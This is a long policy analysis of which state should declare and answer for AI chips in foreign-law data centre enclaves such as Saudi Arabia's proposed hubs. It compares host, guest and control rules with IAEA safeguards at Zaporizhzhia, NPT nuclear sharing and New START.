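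The IAEA recognises only Ukraine's safeguards agreement at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant. Its *Nuclear Safety, Security and Safeguards in Ukraine* (2025), a report by the director general, lists the plant among the Ukrainian sites where the agency works under Ukraine's 1998 safeguards agreement and 2006 additional protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. The agency also complies with an October 2022 UN General Assembly resolution that declared Russia's attempted annexation of the region invalid. But Russia and Ukraine both claim the right to license the plant's reactors. In June 2025, the agency's team there learned that Russia's nuclear regulator would inspect two reactors whose Ukrainian licences were about to expire.

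On 4 March 2022, Ukraine told the IAEA in a special report that it had lost control over the nuclear material at every facility on the site. It had already sent a special report about Chernobyl on 25 February, and in July it sent a third about three smaller locations in the south-east. Ukraine's agreement still covered the material, but the agency knew that Ukraine could not confirm what was there. A host state that could no longer get information from an enclave could file the same kind of report.

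Russia may not have accepted that Ukraine's agreement still applied. Arms Control Wonk's *ZNPP*, published shortly after the annexation announcement, inferred that Russia would regard the agreement as irrelevant on territory it claimed, and predicted that Russia might end inspections. In 2014, Russia had taken over a research reactor in Sevastopol, Crimea, and stopped routine IAEA checks there. The agency then relied partly on information that Russian sources passed on discreetly. It still treats Sevastopol as Ukrainian, according to a former board member of Ukraine's nuclear regulator whose comments RFE/RL reported in 2024, but this did not get inspectors into the reactor.

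Safeguards at Zaporizhzhia have gone better than the article predicted. IAEA teams, usually including safeguards inspectors, have been at Ukraine's nuclear plants since 2022. According to the director general's report, all data from the agency's cameras, seals and automatic monitors in Ukraine reached its headquarters between June and August 2025. Satellite images were essential for preparing inspections, particularly at Zaporizhzhia. The agency found no sign that anyone had diverted nuclear material.

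However, the inspectors cannot go everywhere they ask to. In July 2025, after a drone attack on the plant's training centre, the IAEA team asked to see the damage and did not get permission. According to an IAEA update of February 2026, its teams had had no access to the plant's switchyard for several years because of "security restrictions". The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 7* (2026), delivered to the agency's board in September, again called on Russia to give the IAEA timely access to all the locations, information and staff it asked for. These complaints show that the state in control of the site decides where inspectors can go, even though the IAEA's safeguards agreement is with another state. They mostly concern nuclear safety, so they do not mean that inspectors have lost track of the fuel.

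By late November 2026, all six reactors at the Zaporizhzhia plant were in cold shutdown and the plant was running on diesel generators for the 28th time in the war, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026). The IAEA was trying to arrange a ninth local ceasefire for crews to repair the one remaining power line.

A state that is responsible for facilities it cannot open to inspectors can miss out on a clean safeguards finding. The IAEA gives a country its "broader conclusion" when it finds that all nuclear material there has remained in peaceful use. Ukrinform's *IAEA has no access to control of nuclear material in territories occupied* reported a Ukrainian diplomat's statement to the UN that the agency could not reach this conclusion for Ukraine in 2020, because Russia occupied Crimea and parts of Donetsk and Luhansk and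 inspectors could not get in. A host state could be in the same position if a foreign operator refused to admit inspectors, and it would get less sympathy because it had invited the operator.

The fuel's suppliers also had claims. Four of the six reactors used fuel that the American company Westinghouse had made in Sweden, according to Arms Control Wonk. A 1998 agreement between the United States and Ukraine made IAEA safeguards a condition of supply. If the agency ever stopped applying them, the two governments would have to arrange an equivalent. American export licences for Nvidia chips in an enclave could similarly give the United States a say in what happened to the chips, while Saudi Arabia could still be the state that declared them.

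### A host that cannot see inside

The main objection to the host-state rule is that the host may not know what it is declaring. If Saudi officials could not enter a Private Hub, the Saudi declaration might only repeat what the guest chose to report.

INFCIRC/153 assumes a much better-informed state. Each government must keep its own accounts of nuclear material, using a system that measures what arrives and leaves and takes stock of what remains. The IAEA makes full use of those accounts and tests them with independent measurements. When it decides how often to inspect, it also considers how independent a plant's operators are of the people who keep the state's accounts. A Saudi official who forwarded an American operator's numbers without being able to check them would contribute very little to this system.

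Even in an ordinary data centre, a government may struggle to find out how many chips there are. Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed ten experts, three of them from large cloud providers, and none would or could say how many AI chips were in a region. The companies treat these figures as highly confidential. Their census could therefore count regions and record which types of chip each offered, but not how many. A government would need legal powers to demand the numbers for an official count, and it could give those powers away in an enclave agreement. Richardson and colleagues note that claiming jurisdiction doesn't by itself let a government obtain data or restrict the use of compute. Its ability to do so also depends on its power to enforce, the company's cooperation and existing international agreements.

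### Disclosure as a condition of hosting

A defender of the host-state rule can reply that the host should ask for the information before giving up any authority. The hub agreement could require the guest to provide a list of chips with serial numbers, keep the list up to date, and admit international inspectors even where the guest excluded Saudi inspectors. The host could also make failure to disclose a ground for ending the agreement.

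The host could also count the chips on their way in, as the IAEA does when it checks fuel at unpacking. Nuclear accountants work with a "book inventory", which is the last physical count plus arrivals and minus departures. They call the difference between this figure and a new physical count "material unaccounted for":

$$\text{unaccounted for} = (\text{last count} + \text{arrivals} - \text{departures}) - \text{new count}$$

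Suppose Saudi customs recorded 50,000 H100-equivalents entering a new hub and 2,000 leaving as scrap. The book inventory would be 48,000, which Saudi officials could calculate without entering the hub. If an international inspector then found 47,200 inside, someone would have to explain the missing 800.

The table extends this comparison to other parts of the nuclear system. The entries for chips are inferences from the model agreement, not terms of any AI proposal.

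| Nuclear safeguards | Possible equivalent for an enclave | Could the host do it from outside? |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of imports, with quantity and destination | Customs notice with chip types and serial numbers | Yes |
| Book inventory | Record of chips entering and leaving | Yes, if it controls the gate |
| Physical inventory | Count of the chips in the racks | No |
| Seals and cameras | Seals on racks and cables, cameras at the doors | Only at the doors |
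| Records of how a plant uses its material | Logs of computing jobs | No |

The reply depends on the host having more bargaining power than the guest, and it might not. Saudi Arabia may need an American guest, and the export-controlled chips that could come with it, more than the guest needs Saudi Arabia. Other countries also want to host enclaves, so a guest that disliked Saudi disclosure terms could ask the United Arab Emirates for easier ones. An AI agreement could reduce this pressure by requiring every party to put the same disclosure clause in all its hub agreements. Hosts outside the agreement could still offer easier terms, and parties would have to renegotiate any hub agreements they had already signed.

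### Where the comparison with nuclear fuel fails

Chips should be easier to account for than uranium because they are separate items with serial numbers. Enrichment plants handle uranium as a gas, and every measurement has some error, so a small discrepancy may not mean that any is missing. Nuclear fuel is a good comparison if an agreement limits how many chips a state may have.

IAEA-style safeguards work much less well for a limit on training runs. An inspector can detect diverted nuclear fuel by weighing what remains, but a forbidden training run leaves every chip in its rack. An intact seal on a container of spent fuel is good evidence that nobody has removed any, whereas a seal on a server rack would show only that nobody had opened it, not what the chips had been training.

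The use of computing power can also pass from one customer to another while the chips stay where they are. Public cloud services are available on demand and many customers share them, as Lehdonvirta and colleagues explain, and a customer can rent chips by the hour. The nuclear transfer rule relies on two weeks' notice and an agreed point of handover, so it cannot apply when a company in Seoul uses a data centre in Riyadh for three hours. Gronau is the nearest nuclear equivalent, but the customer's uranium still has to arrive there by lorry or train.

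Inspections would also need to come at shorter notice. The model agreement gives states at least 24 hours' notice of routine inspections at the most sensitive facilities and a week's notice elsewhere, although the IAEA may make some visits unannounced. A week is too long when a large cluster could exceed the MIRI draft's training limit in little more than a day. An operator could finish the run, copy the model to another country and switch the chips to serving ordinary customers before the inspectors arrived.

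The nuclear precedent is also of little help with the most important parties to an AI agreement. Article III places its duties on states without nuclear weapons, whereas the MIRI draft is mainly about restraining the United States and China, which both have nuclear weapons. No conflict of duties arises at Akkuyu because Russia is exempt from Article III's duties. If an American hub stood in Saudi Arabia under an agreement that bound both countries, each could have a duty to report the same chips, and the agreement would need an explicit rule that the host's declaration came first.

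The host would still depend on the operator's logs for information about training runs. In a Private or Extended Hub, the guest state's law would govern those logs, so the guest could order the operator to produce them, while the host might have to request them.

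## The case for the guest state

If an agreement requires states to report what AI chips are doing as well as where they are, the guest state has an advantage over the host. The guest state can order the operator to hand over its logs, require it to hold a licence, and punish it for breaking the licence conditions. The host has agreed to give up most of these powers.

### Licences, logs and fines

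Suppose Germany had an Extended Hub in Saudi Arabia with 20,000 H100-equivalents, and a German company ran it. The licence would require the company to list the chips by serial number, log every computing job, and notify the German authorities before any training run above an agreed threshold. Officials could compare the logs with invoices and electricity bills, and a German court could fine the company if it lied. Germany would then pass the figures on to the other parties.

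Saudi Arabia could count the chips at customs, but it would depend on Germany or the operator for nearly everything else. According to O'Connell's *KSA*, a note for the law firm Bird & Bird, Saudi authorities could enter a Private Hub only to deal with critical threats such as a fire or a national emergency. A suspected training run might not count as a critical threat.

The guest state's powers matter most for enforcing advance reports. Twenty thousand H100s could reach the MIRI draft's reporting threshold of $10^{22}$ operations in under half an hour, too quickly for an official monitoring electricity use to react. The operator therefore has to report the job beforehand, and the guest state can penalise it if it doesn't.

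Some guest states would already collect part of this information. Nils Rauer, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, suggested that a Saudi hub could let European Union laws, including the AI Act, apply there without a complex procedure. Developers must notify the European Commission of models above the Act's threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP. The MIRI draft's limits are stricter, so a European guest would need to lower the threshold, but it would not have to create a new reporting system.

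According to O'Connell, foreign courts could order the Saudi provider in a Virtual Hub to produce, disclose or preserve a customer's content. Al Tamimi & Company write that the foreign state's authorities "shall exercise appropriate oversight, investigation and enforcement powers" over the content, which sounds more like a duty than a permission. Training code and data would presumably count as content, but the provider's own usage records might not. In that case, a foreign court could find out what a customer had trained without learning how much computation the training used.

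### The operator's home state is a different state

Under the nationality principle, a state can regulate its own companies abroad even without a hub agreement. If an American company ran an ordinary data centre in Riyadh, the United States could forbid the company to rent out chips for certain training runs and require a yearly report. It could enforce these rules without sending anyone to Riyadh, because the company has offices, money and executives in America.

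Richardson and colleagues call an operator that gives its home government this kind of authority a "jurisdictional hook". They note that the United States and China both have laws requiring their companies to comply with government requests for data, wherever the companies store it. They also take up an earlier proposal by Lennart Heim and others that operators could keep records for governments, verify AI companies' reports of their compute use, and enforce rules against those companies.

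Governments claim jurisdiction on this principle less often than on territory, and Richardson and colleagues expect that the United States would probably have to negotiate its claims with the countries where the data centres are. A company can't obey both governments if one orders it to disclose a log and the other forbids it to. This conflict should be rarer in an enclave, because the host has agreed to let the guest's law apply.

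It is easy to assume that the guest state and the operator's home state are the same, but they need not be:

| Data centre in Saudi Arabia | State whose law applies inside | Operator's home state |
|---|---|---|
| Private Hub that the French government runs | France | France |
| Extended Hub under French law, American operator | France | United States |
| Extended Hub under American law, American operator | United States | United States |
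| Virtual Hub with a German customer | Germany, for the customer's content | Saudi Arabia |
| Ordinary American-run data centre | Saudi Arabia | United States |

In the second row, France's authority comes from its agreement with Saudi Arabia. That authority covers everything the agreement places under French law, which could include customers from other countries, but it lasts only as long as Saudi Arabia allows. American authority covers only the operator, but it doesn't depend on Saudi consent and would continue if the hub agreement ended. If the operator sold the business to a Japanese company, France would still be the guest state, but the United States would lose its authority.

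A company's nationality can also be hard to determine. An American cloud company, for instance, would presumably have to set up a Saudi subsidiary to run a Virtual Hub. The United States could put pressure on the parent company, but Saudi Arabia could reasonably say that the provider was one of its own companies.

The guest state, whose law applies inside the data zone, is the better choice of the two for making a declaration. Its agreement with Saudi Arabia identifies it, and according to O'Connell a Saudi authority would also keep a register of all hubs, listing the foreign state and the agreements for each. If Saudi Arabia shared that register, the other parties could see which state owed them a declaration without investigating who owned the operator.

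### Who runs data centres outside the United States

Richardson and colleagues tried to measure how often an operator's home government could claim authority over a data centre abroad. In the second and third quarters of 2024, they used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to look for projects in 193 countries, and checked the results by hand. They found 775 projects in 123 countries, some only planned, worth about $360 billion in total. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the data centre or provided cloud services there, but not if it supplied only money or hardware. Most projects did not publish their chip counts, so the researchers used investment value as a stand-in for computing capacity.

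| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment value | Share of value, AI projects only |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese, including in China | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| From the host country, other than China | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| From any other country | 12% | Negligible | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies ran about 75 per cent, by value, of the projects whose operator the researchers could identify. That was more than four times the share run by companies from the host country. In 26 countries, American companies ran every project with a known operator and a known value, while Chinese companies did so in eight. Saudi Arabia was one of only five countries with both American and Chinese operators.

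The missing operators are the largest weakness. Some projects were still being planned and may not have chosen an operator. Richardson and colleagues also warn that some governments deliberately underreport their computing projects, and that the figures probably understate what Chinese companies run. Investment is an imperfect measure of capacity, since the same money buys more building work in India than in Norway. The data also end before the United States announced its AI deals with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates in May 2025.

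These results show how much a home government might be able to reach through its companies. They are weak evidence about guest states, because the dataset records where the operator is headquartered, not whose law applies in the building. An American company's data centre in Ireland is under Irish law, so Ireland would still declare it under a guest-state rule. Very few of the 775 projects are likely to be enclaves, so the rule would move far less compute between registers than one might infer from the 48 per cent figure.

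### The Saudi clause on international obligations

Saudi Arabia's draft law seems to support the guest-state rule for Private Hubs. Reed Smith's summary says the guest country "is responsible for ensuring compliance with all relevant international legal requirements". Al Tamimi & Company writes that operations must follow international law but does not specify who must ensure this. Both firms paraphrase the clause, so their exact wording is weak evidence of what it requires. CST, the Saudi regulator, describes the law as aligned with "relevant international treaty frameworks" but does not name any.

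If France had a Private Hub and both countries joined an agreement on AI compute, that agreement's limits would presumably be among the "relevant" requirements. Saudi Arabia could hold France to them and, in a serious case, end the hub agreement. But the other parties to the compute agreement could not rely on the clause. A Saudi statute can't impose duties on France, so France's duty would come from signing the bilateral hub agreement. France would owe that duty only to Saudi Arabia, as with the guarantee for an Extended Hub.

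The general law of treaties supports the same conclusion. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state without that state's consent. Two states can deliberately give rights to others, but nothing in the firms' summaries suggests that the Saudi drafters intended this. If the French hub carried out a forbidden training run, Japan would have to base its complaint on the AI agreement.

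Saudi Arabia couldn't use the clause to escape its own duties either. If the AI agreement required every party to declare the chips on its territory, a promise from France to declare them would not release Saudi Arabia from that duty. The same convention bars a state from using its domestic law as an excuse for breaking a treaty. The two governments could still agree that France would prepare the declaration, but Saudi Arabia would answer to the other parties if France got it wrong.

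The clause could leave a gap if the guest state has not joined the AI agreement. The agreement might then not be a "relevant" requirement for that guest, and under a pure guest-state rule no party would have to declare the chips. The parties could close the gap by agreeing to host enclaves only for one another, or by requiring the host to declare the chips whenever the guest is not a party.

A fairly short addition to the AI agreement would let every party enforce the guest's promise. Each party would commit to declaring the chips in any facility abroad where its own law applied by agreement with the host. Saudi Arabia's clause would then only repeat a duty that France already owed every party.

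### The host can still switch the hub off

A host has a lot of power over an enclave even if its officials never go inside. In *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) point out that a government can more easily regulate and inspect a company that has sunk money into its territory than one that serves it from another continent. They think a country with even a single-digit percentage of the world's AI infrastructure could do real damage if it could credibly take that share offline. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) similarly warns American policymakers that host governments may have legal powers to make companies disclose data or alter operations, and that they gain leverage because moving a data centre is expensive.

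Both papers are mainly about ordinary data centres under local law, and a hub agreement would give some of these powers away. The host would keep control of the electricity supply and the right to end the agreement. It could use these to stop a hub but not to find out what the hub is doing. Cutting the power would end every lawful job in the building along with a forbidden training run, so a host would want good evidence first. Most of that evidence would be in logs that the guest controls.

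The host's right to end the agreement creates a practical problem, because a guest-state rule needs a date on which the chips pass to the host's register. The wind-down period could provide that date. The MIRI draft schedules register updates every 90 days, so a 120-day wind-down would include at least one more update from the guest. That update could list the chips still in the building, and the host could check the list before taking over.

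A guest would also need the host's help after an attack. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services facilities, two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. Amazon confirmed structural damage, power cuts, and water damage from fire suppression systems. If the United States had been responsible for declaring the chips there, it would have had to find out how many still worked, at sites where another state's police and emergency services were in charge. A dishonest operator could report working chips as destroyed and move them elsewhere. The guest would struggle to rule that out without help from the host's customs officers.

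### Small guests and lenient guests

Estonia has about 1.3 million people and Monaco about 39,000. Either can supervise a room that holds its own records, but supervising thousands of chips that a company rents to outside customers is a much larger job. Even the United States has had trouble keeping track of chips abroad. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan 2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security, cites an estimate that smugglers took about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024. One shipment was worth almost twice the responsible American agency's annual enforcement budget of $57 million. A licensed operator at a known address is easier to supervise than a smuggler, but a small guest state would have far fewer people to do it than the United States has.

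A small guest state doesn't need to employ all the experts itself. It could require the operator to pay for an independent audit, or ask the agreement's inspectors to do the technical work. The guest state mainly has to supply the legal authority to make the operator cooperate, and a small state like Monaco can pass a law to do that as well as the United States can.

A guest state that doesn't want to supervise its operators would be a more serious problem. In shipping, many owners register their vessels in countries where they do little business, because the fees are low or the authorities are lenient. As the law firms describe it, the Saudi draft does not require an Extended Hub's operator to come from the guest state, so a company could look for a government that would let its law apply with little supervision. A Virtual Hub leaves less choice, because the law depends on where the customer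 is based, but a customer might get round that by setting up a subsidiary somewhere convenient.

An AI agreement could require a real connection between the guest state and the operator. The law of the sea already requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state, but this has done little to stop shipowners from registering in lenient states. The operator's home state might be a better safeguard. If an American company chose a lenient guest state, the United States could still use the nationality principle to demand the company's records, and the agreement could require it to do so when the guest state failed to act.

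### "Sovereign" compute on another state's register

Many governments now want their own computing power. Egan reports that the Dutch parliament approved motions for a national cloud under Dutch control, that the European Commission has warned about "excessive dependence" on infrastructure from outside the EU, and that Gulf states are pursuing "sovereign compute" to avoid relying too heavily on American suppliers. A Saudi minister might find it hard to explain why chips bought partly with Saudi money were on Germany's register.

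American aims, by contrast, favour the guest state. In Phillips-Robins and colleagues' financial model, an AI data centre takes about 22 months to go from approval to running chips in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany, not counting any delays from the war with Iran. They estimate that a year's delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre about $550 million over its lifetime, so companies have good reason to build wherever they can start soonest. But Egan wants the most advanced training to stay in the United States and its closest allies, and Brookings worries about foreign legal powers over American machines. An enclave under American law would provide Gulf electricity while reducing Gulf governments' control over the machines.

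A host that cares about sovereignty can refuse to put the chips under foreign law and declare them itself. A guest-state rule would shift responsibility only for chips that the host had agreed to put under another state's law. The host would still collect rent and perhaps taxes, and under a cap on chip holdings it would keep its whole allowance for its own chips.

The American deal with the United Arab Emirates shows how much could depend on that choice. Egan reports that it would let the country import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with 20 per cent for the Emirati company G42 and the rest for American companies building data centres there. If the operator's home state had to declare the chips, 400,000 a year would go on the American register. Under a guest-state rule, all 500,000 would go on the Emirati register, since Egan mentions nothing that would put the data centres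 under American law.

The United States could change that by negotiating enclave status for its companies' share. It might prefer not to if the agreement capped chip holdings, because the chips would count against its own allowance. If the agreement limited only training runs, the United States would give up much less by declaring the chips, and American officials would keep control of the operators' logs.

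## The case for the state in actual control, and nuclear sharing under the NPT

An agreement could also assign the chips to the state in actual control, meaning the state that decides what runs on them and can stop it, regardless of where the chips are or which law governs the hub. This rule is most attractive when the guest state has little to do with the hub. Suppose an American company put 50,000 H100-equivalents in a Saudi Extended Hub, chose Monaco's law for it, and ran everything from Seattle. The host-state rule would make Saudi Arabia responsible for jobs it couldn't see, and the guest-state rule would make Monaco responsible for a company it lacked the staff to supervise. Under a control rule, the United States would be responsible, because American officials could order the company's executives to stop a job and expect them to obey.

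There is a nuclear precedent for this too. The United States keeps nuclear bombs in five countries that have promised not to acquire any. The United States maintains that none of them has broken the promise, because it has never given up control of the bombs.

### What Articles I and II forbid

Under Article I of the NPT, the five nuclear-weapon states undertake not to transfer nuclear weapons "or control over such weapons" to anyone, "directly, or indirectly", and not to help a non-nuclear-weapon state make or acquire them (UNODA, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). Under Article II, non-nuclear-weapon states undertake not to receive such a transfer, make or acquire the weapons, or seek help in making them.

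The international lawyer Hood (2025) points out in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's Gordian Knot* that the treaty does not define "transfer" or "control", and that both words are ambiguous. To transfer something can mean to move it, or to hand over possession or control of it. If the United States flew a bomb to Belgium, it would break the treaty under the first meaning, but not under the second as long as Americans kept possession and control of the bomb. "Control" could mean complete power over a weapon, or only enough influence to restrain its use.

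### American bombs and allied aircraft

American nuclear weapons first arrived in Europe in 1954. From 1957, the United States gave allies nuclear-capable missiles and kits for converting fighter-bombers to carry atomic bombs, according to PIR Center's *Russia US Nuclear Nonproliferation Dialogue* (2025). Under agreements with the Netherlands, Italy, West Germany and others, the nuclear weapons themselves stayed in American custody.

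The arrangement is much smaller now. Colangelo (2025), in *The Legality of Nuclear-Weapons Sharing Arrangements Under International Law*, cites an estimate by outside researchers of about 100 American B61 bombs at six air bases in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey.

In peacetime, the United States has custody of the bombs. Some allies assign "dual-capable" aircraft, which can carry either conventional or nuclear weapons, and train their crews for both. In a war, the United States could release bombs for those crews to drop. Writers often call this a dual-key system. According to the lawyer Mika Hayashi, whom Colangelo quotes, the American key is control of the weapon, while the host's key is only a veto over nuclear attacks from its own territory. The host cannot use a bomb that the United States has not released. In a statement updated in May 2026, NATO describes the American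 role as "absolute control and custody".

### The American reading of the treaty

Most of the NPT negotiations took place in a committee of eighteen nations in Geneva. Britain's delegate argued that proliferation occurs only when a state can fire nuclear weapons without a nuclear-weapon state's agreement. The Soviet Union wanted to keep allied soldiers away from the weapons and allied governments out of decisions about them, but its proposals did not rule out stationing weapons abroad under a nuclear-weapon state's command. Non-aligned states wanted a stricter rule. India asked why members of alliances should get special treatment, and said there "cannot be three categories of nations".

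By April 1966 the committee was stuck, so the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the two articles directly. The Americans gave up a plan for a nuclear force that NATO members would run jointly, but kept their existing arrangements, partly by drafting words that each side could read in its own way. On 28 April 1967 they sent the Soviets their interpretation in writing. They wrote that the treaty did not deal with deployments on allied territory because these involved no transfer of weapons or control "unless and until a decision were made to go to war", and that after such a decision the treaty would no longer apply.

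The Soviet Union neither endorsed this reading nor publicly contradicted it. Colangelo argues that its silence amounted to acceptance, and that "transfer" and "control" therefore have a special meaning in the treaty that allows nuclear sharing. On this view, the two main negotiators' understanding carries the most weight.

Hood replies that an understanding between two negotiators counts only if the others shared it. The United States did not publish its reading until eight days after the treaty opened for signature, when 56 states had signed. A Swedish diplomat said in 1999 that Sweden had signed without knowing about it. Hood concludes that the two articles neither clearly permit nor clearly forbid stationing, which fits the record better. But some of the record supports the American side. India complained during the negotiations that the final text did not deal with stationing weapons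 abroad or training allied forces, so at least one critic also thought the ban had a gap. The first review conference, in 1975, declared that all parties had faithfully observed both articles, while both superpowers openly kept nuclear weapons in other countries.

In April 1968 Nicholas Katzenbach, a senior State Department official, wrote that Articles I and II of the NPT did not explicitly approve the nuclear sharing arrangements, because the Soviets would not endorse them. NATO therefore overstates the record when it says the two superpowers "codified" the arrangements before they agreed on the final text.

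The wartime part of the American argument is much weaker. Nothing in the treaty suspends it during a war, and a party withdrawing because of extraordinary events must give three months' notice. In 1985 the parties also agreed on the aim of preventing further proliferation "under any circumstances". According to Hood, the rules of interpretation settle only one point, which is that the United States may not hand control of its bombs to allied forces even in a war.

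### The objectors, and Russia's change of position

Many non-nuclear states have objected to sharing since the treaty came into force. In 1985 Sri Lanka argued that placing a weapon on another state's soil was itself a transfer. At the 1995 conference the Philippines asked the Netherlands whether it was a nuclear-weapon state. In 2022 the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries, called sharing a clear violation of both articles. The objections from 1985 and 1995 conflict with a 2024 NATO factsheet, which says that all parties had long accepted the arrangements, including Russia until 2015.

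Russia joined the objectors at the 2015 review conference. It said the United States and its allies broke both articles when servicemen from non-nuclear states trained to use nuclear weapons and took part in planning. It repeated the accusation in 2022.

In March 2023, President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia would station tactical nuclear weapons in Belarus, just as the United States did with its allies. Belarus had removed its commitment to be nuclear-free from its constitution in 2022. Putin said the first warheads arrived by June 2023, and President Alexander Lukashenko said in December that the deliveries were complete. Russia told the UN that the weapons were fully under its control, which is essentially the American argument. Russia's foreign ministry also argued that the two countries formed a "Union State" with a single territory, in which case the weapons would hardly have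 gone abroad.

Lukashenko has described the arrangement differently, claiming a personal veto over the weapons' use and saying, "These are our weapons and we will use them." Colangelo concludes that the deployment is legal if Russia keeps ultimate authority over the weapons and illegal if Belarus gets it. On that reading, the legality depends on which state holds that authority, which no outsider can check.

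The arrangement was still in place in late 2026. In May, Russian and Belarusian forces practised delivering mock nuclear warheads to Belarusian missile units, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *In The Latest Russia-Belarus Non-Strategic Nuclear Exercise, Putin and Lukashenka Show Teeth* (2026). The Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Лукашенко допустил вывоз из Белоруссии ракет, способных нести ядерное оружие* (2026) reported that on 25 November Lukashenko said he was ready to compromise on removing nuclear-capable missiles if the West did not move weapons closer to Russia's borders. A host can apparently bargain over whether weapons stay even if it does not control them.

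The NPT's parties have not settled the question either. Their 2026 review conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, the third failure in a row (Arms Control Association, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026). The main obstacle was a sentence about Iran. Hood suggests that opponents of sharing should rely instead on Article VI, which requires parties to pursue nuclear disarmament in good faith. That argument does not depend on who controls the weapons.

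### Bombs that no host declares

Under the American reading of the NPT, Germany can host American bombs, train pilots to drop them and still be a non-nuclear-weapon state. A control rule for compute would give hosts a similar benefit, since chips under foreign control would not count against their allowance.

The rule also meant that host states do not declare the nuclear weapons on their territory and IAEA inspectors do not see them. The hosts' safeguards cover only material in peaceful activities, which excludes weapons, and the NPT does not require the United States to report its weapons to the agency.

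No arms control treaty has ever required a count of the American nuclear bombs in Europe. The main American agreements with Moscow limited long-range weapons. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which brought Soviet inspectors to American bases in Europe, covered ground-launched missiles. None of them covered bombs for fighter aircraft. According to Colangelo, the number of American warheads abroad fell below 1,000 by 1993 and below 200 by 2011, but no treaty required the United States to show anyone that it had removed the bombs.

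The control test only partly explains this gap. Under the test, the United States answered for the bombs, but the NPT did not require it to declare them. An AI agreement could assign a hub's chips to the state in control and also require that state to declare them. A gap would then remain only if that state was outside the agreement or denied being in control.

States would be more likely to deny control of chips than of bombs. The United States benefits from claiming control of its bombs in Europe, because the claim keeps its allies within the NPT and no treaty limits how many bombs it may keep there. Under a cap on chip holdings, a state that admitted control would use up part of its own allowance, so each government would have a reason to say that another was in charge. The nuclear sharing precedent therefore gives little reason to expect governments to be honest about control when honesty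 would put them at a disadvantage.

### Banning the arrangement instead

Parties could avoid the question of control by banning enclaves for AI. New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia on long-range nuclear weapons, had a similar ban in Article IV, paragraph 11, which barred each country from basing strategic arms covered by the treaty outside its own territory. Heavy bombers could go abroad temporarily if the other side received notice, and submarines could visit foreign ports. The ban did not affect the American bombs in Europe, because the treaty did not cover weapons for fighter aircraft.

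Under this rule, each missile was located in the state that controlled it. Each country's inspectors could look for the other's missiles on the other's territory without permission from a third government. New START expired in February 2026, and the ban lapsed with it.

A ban could also apply to the host. In the NPT negotiations, Latin American states proposed wording that would have required each party to prohibit anyone from storing, installing or deploying nuclear weapons on its territory. The NPT does not include this wording, but nearly identical wording is in the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which keeps nuclear weapons out of Latin America and the Caribbean. Under that treaty, a host may not have nuclear weapons on its territory, regardless of who controls them.

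An AI agreement could copy either version. It could bar each party from running large clusters abroad under its own law, or from hosting large clusters under another state's law. Estonia's server room in Luxembourg would presumably be small enough to be allowed. A narrower version could let hubs run finished models but not train new ones above an agreed threshold, though someone would then have to check how the hubs used their chips.

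A ban would be easier to agree before governments had built much. The United States and Russia gave up very little in Article IV of New START, because neither had strategic missiles based abroad in 2010. AI enclaves are in a similar position in 2026, with Saudi Arabia's hub law still a draft. A ban would be much harder to accept once host governments had invested in buildings and power stations and companies depended on the computing capacity.

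### Who would control each type of Saudi hub

If the parties allowed enclaves, they would have to apply the control test to arrangements less clear than nuclear sharing, where American personnel guard American bombs. The table gives the most plausible reading of which state controls each hub type in the Saudi draft. These readings are inferences, because no AI proposal applies a control test to the hubs.

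| | Private Hub | Extended Hub | Virtual Hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the jobs | The guest government | The operator and its customers | The customers |
| Who can legally order a job to stop | The guest state | The guest state, and perhaps the operator's home state | Saudi Arabia, and perhaps the customer's home state |
| Who can cut the power | Saudi Arabia | Saudi Arabia | Saudi Arabia |
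| State most plausibly in control | The guest state | The guest state, or the operator's home state if the guest does not supervise | Saudi Arabia |

Saudi Arabia could probably cut the power to all three. If that were enough for control, the test would always lead to the same result as the host-state rule. The nuclear precedent suggests it isn't enough. A host can prevent a nuclear attack by refusing to let an aircraft take off, but it can't order one. Likewise, a host can end a training run by cutting the electricity, but it can't start one or choose which model the chips train.

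Colangelo thinks nuclear sharing is legal but questions this distinction, finding it hard to see how a veto over a launch is not "some degree of control". Defenders say the veto simply comes with sovereignty over territory, but Colangelo calls this argument "rather anemic" because states can give up territorial rights by treaty. An AI agreement could avoid the dispute by defining control as the power both to direct computing jobs and to stop them.

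That definition works for a Private Hub, where the guest government does both. In an Extended Hub, a company schedules the jobs. Governments often restrict what companies do but seldom tell them which models to train, so strictly speaking there might be no state in control. The test would have to be which state can make the company obey.

Colangelo asks whether an allied pilot who drops an American bomb has ultimate control over it. One answer is no, because the pilot cannot take off with the bomb until the United States releases it. An engineer who starts a training run is in a similar position if the company first needs a government's permission. A guest state that had to approve every large run would have control similar to that of the United States over the bomb. If runs went ahead without its approval and it never asked for the logs, its control would be mostly nominal.

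In the Seattle example, Monaco's law would apply, but the United States would be in control unless Monaco actually supervised the company. The main advantage of a control test over the guest-state rule is that a company could not escape supervision by choosing a lenient guest state. The test gives a less certain answer when two governments have power over the operator. If a South Korean company ran a hub under American law, the United States could give it orders under the hub agreement and South Korea could give orders to its directors in Seoul. Nobody would know which state was in control until the orders conflicted and the company had to choose which to obey.

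Control of the jobs in a Virtual Hub changes with every customer, so the test of actual control would have to apply to the machines, which stay under Saudi control.

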